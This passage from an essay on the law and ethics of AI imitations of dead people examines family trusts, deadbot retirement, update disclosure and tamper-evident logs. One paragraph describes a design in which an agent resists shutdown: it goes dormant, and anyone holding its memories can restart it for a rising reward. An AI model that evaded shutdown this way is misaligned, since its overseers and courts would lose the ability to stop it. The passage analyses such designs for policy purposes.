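In practice, the hosting company often decides whether a model is deleted. At the panel, Morris imagined a company that learned a customer had become dependent on an avatar of his grandfather and demanded "five thousand dollars a month, or else we're gonna delete Grandpa". Helen's descendants could face similar pressure if their trust required the bank to consult a model that only one company could run. Giving only the family the power to delete the model could also be a mistake, since a relative who disliked its advice on one payment might delete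 it permanently.

The rules could let anyone the imitation directly affects have it paused for thirty days, but require a court order or the agreement of most of a group Helen had named to shut it down permanently. Repeated requests for a pause could still be a nuisance, so a judge would need to be able to refuse them. The trust's terms should also require the bank to carry on without the imitation during a pause. Otherwise one cousin could block another's payment by having it paused.

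Shutting down an agent fails if someone keeps a copy and restarts it. Hu and Long's design deliberately allows this. If the agent's operator disappears, the agent goes dormant, and anyone who can prove they possess its memories may restart it for a reward that rises over time. Hu and Long concede that the network is not literally unstoppable, since it depends on people who maintain the software and run the computers. A court could issue orders against the people it can reach, but stopping one agent might require disrupting services for many unrelated users.

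Conventional companies can also get around a shutdown. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) describes Project December, a website where users simulate conversations with the dead. It originally ran on an OpenAI model. OpenAI reportedly cut off its access in 2021 for breaking safety guidelines, and the site suspended operations for a time before returning with its own technology.

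### Retiring deadbots

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska invented three services to show what could go wrong with "deadbots", their term for AI simulations of dead people. In one, a dying man called Henry secretly builds a deadbot of himself for his adult children, Rebecca and Simon. Simon ignores the invitation to use it and receives a stream of reminders, some written by the deadbot. Rebecca finds the deadbot comforting at first, but the daily conversations exhaust her. They ask the company to switch it off, but the company refuses because Henry has paid for twenty years.

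Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose that services obtain consent from the living people who will use a deadbot as well as from the person it represents. Users should be able to withdraw at any time, and should not get messages outside the service. Companies should retire a deadbot at the request of the people who supplied the data and created it, or after a period without use. They cite Google's policy of deleting accounts after at least two years of inactivity, but do not specify a period for deadbots.

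These rules would help Rebecca and Simon indirectly. Henry supplied the data himself, so the proposals do not clearly let his children demand that the deadbot be retired. But if both stopped using it, the company would retire it for disuse. If Simon alone stopped, he would be free of it and Rebecca could keep it. This seems fair for a private chatbot, because one relative should not be able to take it away from another.

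The inactivity rule would never retire Helen's model, because the bank consults it before every payment. An institution could keep any imitation active by asking it something once a year. A trust or firm would need a different retirement rule, perhaps a fixed end date or a vote by the people the model's advice affects.

Retiring a ghost can hurt people too. Morris and Brubaker use the term "second death" for the grief of losing someone's ghost after losing the person. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore want companies to handle retirement with dignity, and cite a suggestion that people could hold a ritual to delete a dead person's online remains together. According to Worth, no current platform offers a "digital funeral".

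Automatic deletion could also destroy valuable history. Worth reports that Holocaust museums are asking whether they could build generative ghosts of the last survivors. These ghosts might go unused for two years and still matter later. An operator could switch off the imitation but keep the original recordings, which is cheaper than running a chatbot and preserves what the person said.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would also keep deadbots off social media, and theirs is one of the few proposals to restrict public speech. But they exempt historical public figures, so parties could keep releasing endorsements from dead leaders such as Jayalalithaa. Such recreations probably influence politics the most.

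### Disclosing every update

Disclosure would mainly restrain the operator. A rule could require the operator of Helen's model to tell the bank and the beneficiaries whenever it changed the host model, the instructions or the records. The rule could also require it to publish the model's answers to a fixed set of questions before and after each change. Sam might then discover that the model became stricter about career changes after an upgrade in 2075.

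Hu and Long's design includes a possible way to detect tampering with such a record. It stores changes to the agent's memory in a chain, where each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry. If somebody alters an old entry, the codes that follow no longer match. An ordinary foundation could use the same method without giving its model any money. The chain would show that someone had changed the record, but not whether an update had made the imitation less faithful.

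An operator could still influence the answer through something the log leaves out, such as the wording of a question or a change the host model's supplier made without telling him. The log should therefore include each question and the passages the model used. Many beneficiaries would never read the log, and Waggoner notes that family trust companies, which manage a single family's money, do not even report to federal banking agencies.

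The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Sam might learn from a full record what Helen had written about his grandfather, or his cousins might learn why he needed money. The bank could give each beneficiary only the parts about their own request and let an independent auditor see the rest, but the beneficiaries would then have to trust the auditor.

### Helen's trust after 10, 25 and 100 years

Suppose Helen set up her trust in South Dakota, where it never has to end, and the operator replaces the host model every five years. Under Waggoner's assumptions about family size, the trust would have about 14 living beneficiaries after 25 years and 112 after 100. The table shows how each safeguard would work if used alone.

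| Safeguard | 10 years (2036) | 25 years (2051) | 100 years (2126) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Children who knew Helen can contradict the model | Fewer people can | Nobody who knew her is left |
| 20-year term for the model | The bank consults it | Its role has ended | Its role has ended |
| Two-generation limit | The bank consults it | The bank consults it | The trust ended in 2109 |
| Renewal every ten years | First vote | Two votes so far | Tenth vote |
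| Advice, with the bank's own view recorded first | Few disagreements to study | A pattern may be visible | A long record, but of many different models |
| Court's power to amend | Little reason to use it | Useful if needs have changed | Useful, but Helen's wishes are hard to establish |
| Shutdown by her daughter or a court | The daughter can act | The daughter is old or dead | Only the court is left |
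| Disclosure of updates | Two host models replaced | Five replaced | Twenty replaced |

Most of these safeguards work best in the early years, when the family needs them least. After ten years, Helen's children can still tell the bank if the model sounds nothing like her. After 100, nobody involved will have known Helen, so safeguards that depend on someone noticing a problem will be weak. The fixed terms will still work because they don't require anyone to act.

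For a family trust, a twenty-year term combined with non-binding advice therefore seems the best choice. The bank would have the model's help while relatives could still correct it, and the officer who considered Sam's request in year 54 would have to use her own judgment. The clearest loss would be to someone Helen had known well and worried about, perhaps a grandson with a gambling problem whom the model had rightly refused large sums. Helen could protect him by leaving the bank a written instruction that it could understand without a model.

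The same arrangement could suit the founder's foundation for schools. The case for a twenty-year limit is weaker for a museum's imitation of a historical figure, because visitors are free to ignore the imitation.

### When states compete

A good limit in one state may achieve little if another state attracts business by not imposing it, as South Dakota did with perpetual trusts. If Massachusetts limited imitations to twenty years, a competing state could offer "perpetual founder guidance" and collect the fees. The imitation could run in a third jurisdiction, and the bank could reach it over the internet.

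A federal tax rule would avoid some of this competition because it would apply in every state. The US Treasury under President Obama proposed ending the tax exemption for long trusts ninety years after each trust began. Waggoner thought the plan too weak, partly because it exempted trusts that already existed. He expected rich families to rush to create new ones before the rule took effect. Trusts created later could give their trustees the power to adjust the terms, and the trustees could then wait to see whether Congress repealed the limit before the ninety years were up. Congress had not acted on the proposal when he wrote in 2014.

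Congress could use the same tax exemption to limit imitations, for instance by denying the exemption to any trust that requires its trustee to obey or consult an imitation. Nobody has tried this. The rule would cover many of the trusts most likely to last for centuries, since tax was a major reason for creating them. But it would not deter a settlor who cared more about control than tax, and a trustee could still consult an imitation informally. As with the Treasury's plan, families with existing trusts would probably ask to be excluded, so the rule would be easier to pass before many families had built imitations.

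Technology companies that sell imitations will also resist safeguards, because they would have the same interest in long contracts that bankers and lawyers had in perpetual trusts. Crawford argues that trust law has been moving away from protecting beneficiaries and towards carrying out settlors' wishes. A legislature competing for business has little reason to reverse that.

### Commitments that should outlast their makers

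Expiry dates could end valuable protections as well as harmful control. Suppose the founder also left a forest to a conservation charity, with an imitation of her to judge requests to build there. Roads, houses and mines may last for centuries, so a promise that lapses after twenty years might only delay the damage. American tax law reflects this concern: landowners who want a deduction for giving up the right to develop land must normally make the restriction permanent. On a larger scale, Forethought's paper on lock-in lists a ban on weapons of mass destruction among the goals that a very stable institution might enforce.

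But a commitment can stay in force after the imitation that interprets it is retired. The forest charity could keep a permanent written ban on building after retiring the founder's model. If a company later wanted to put wind turbines among the trees, the charity and the courts would have to decide what the ban meant, as they do now. The founder would still limit what the living could do with the forest, but she would no longer appear to give new orders.

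The drawback of this solution is that the company's lawyers might find a gap in the old wording that the imitation would have closed, and a charity short of money might accept their interpretation. The charity could reduce this risk by writing down the reasons for the ban while people who knew the founder were still alive, and by giving a second charity the right to sue if it abandoned the ban. A lasting imitation might protect the forest more reliably in some cases, but an upgrade could also lead it to approve the turbines, which would give the company the founder's apparent permission to cut down the trees.
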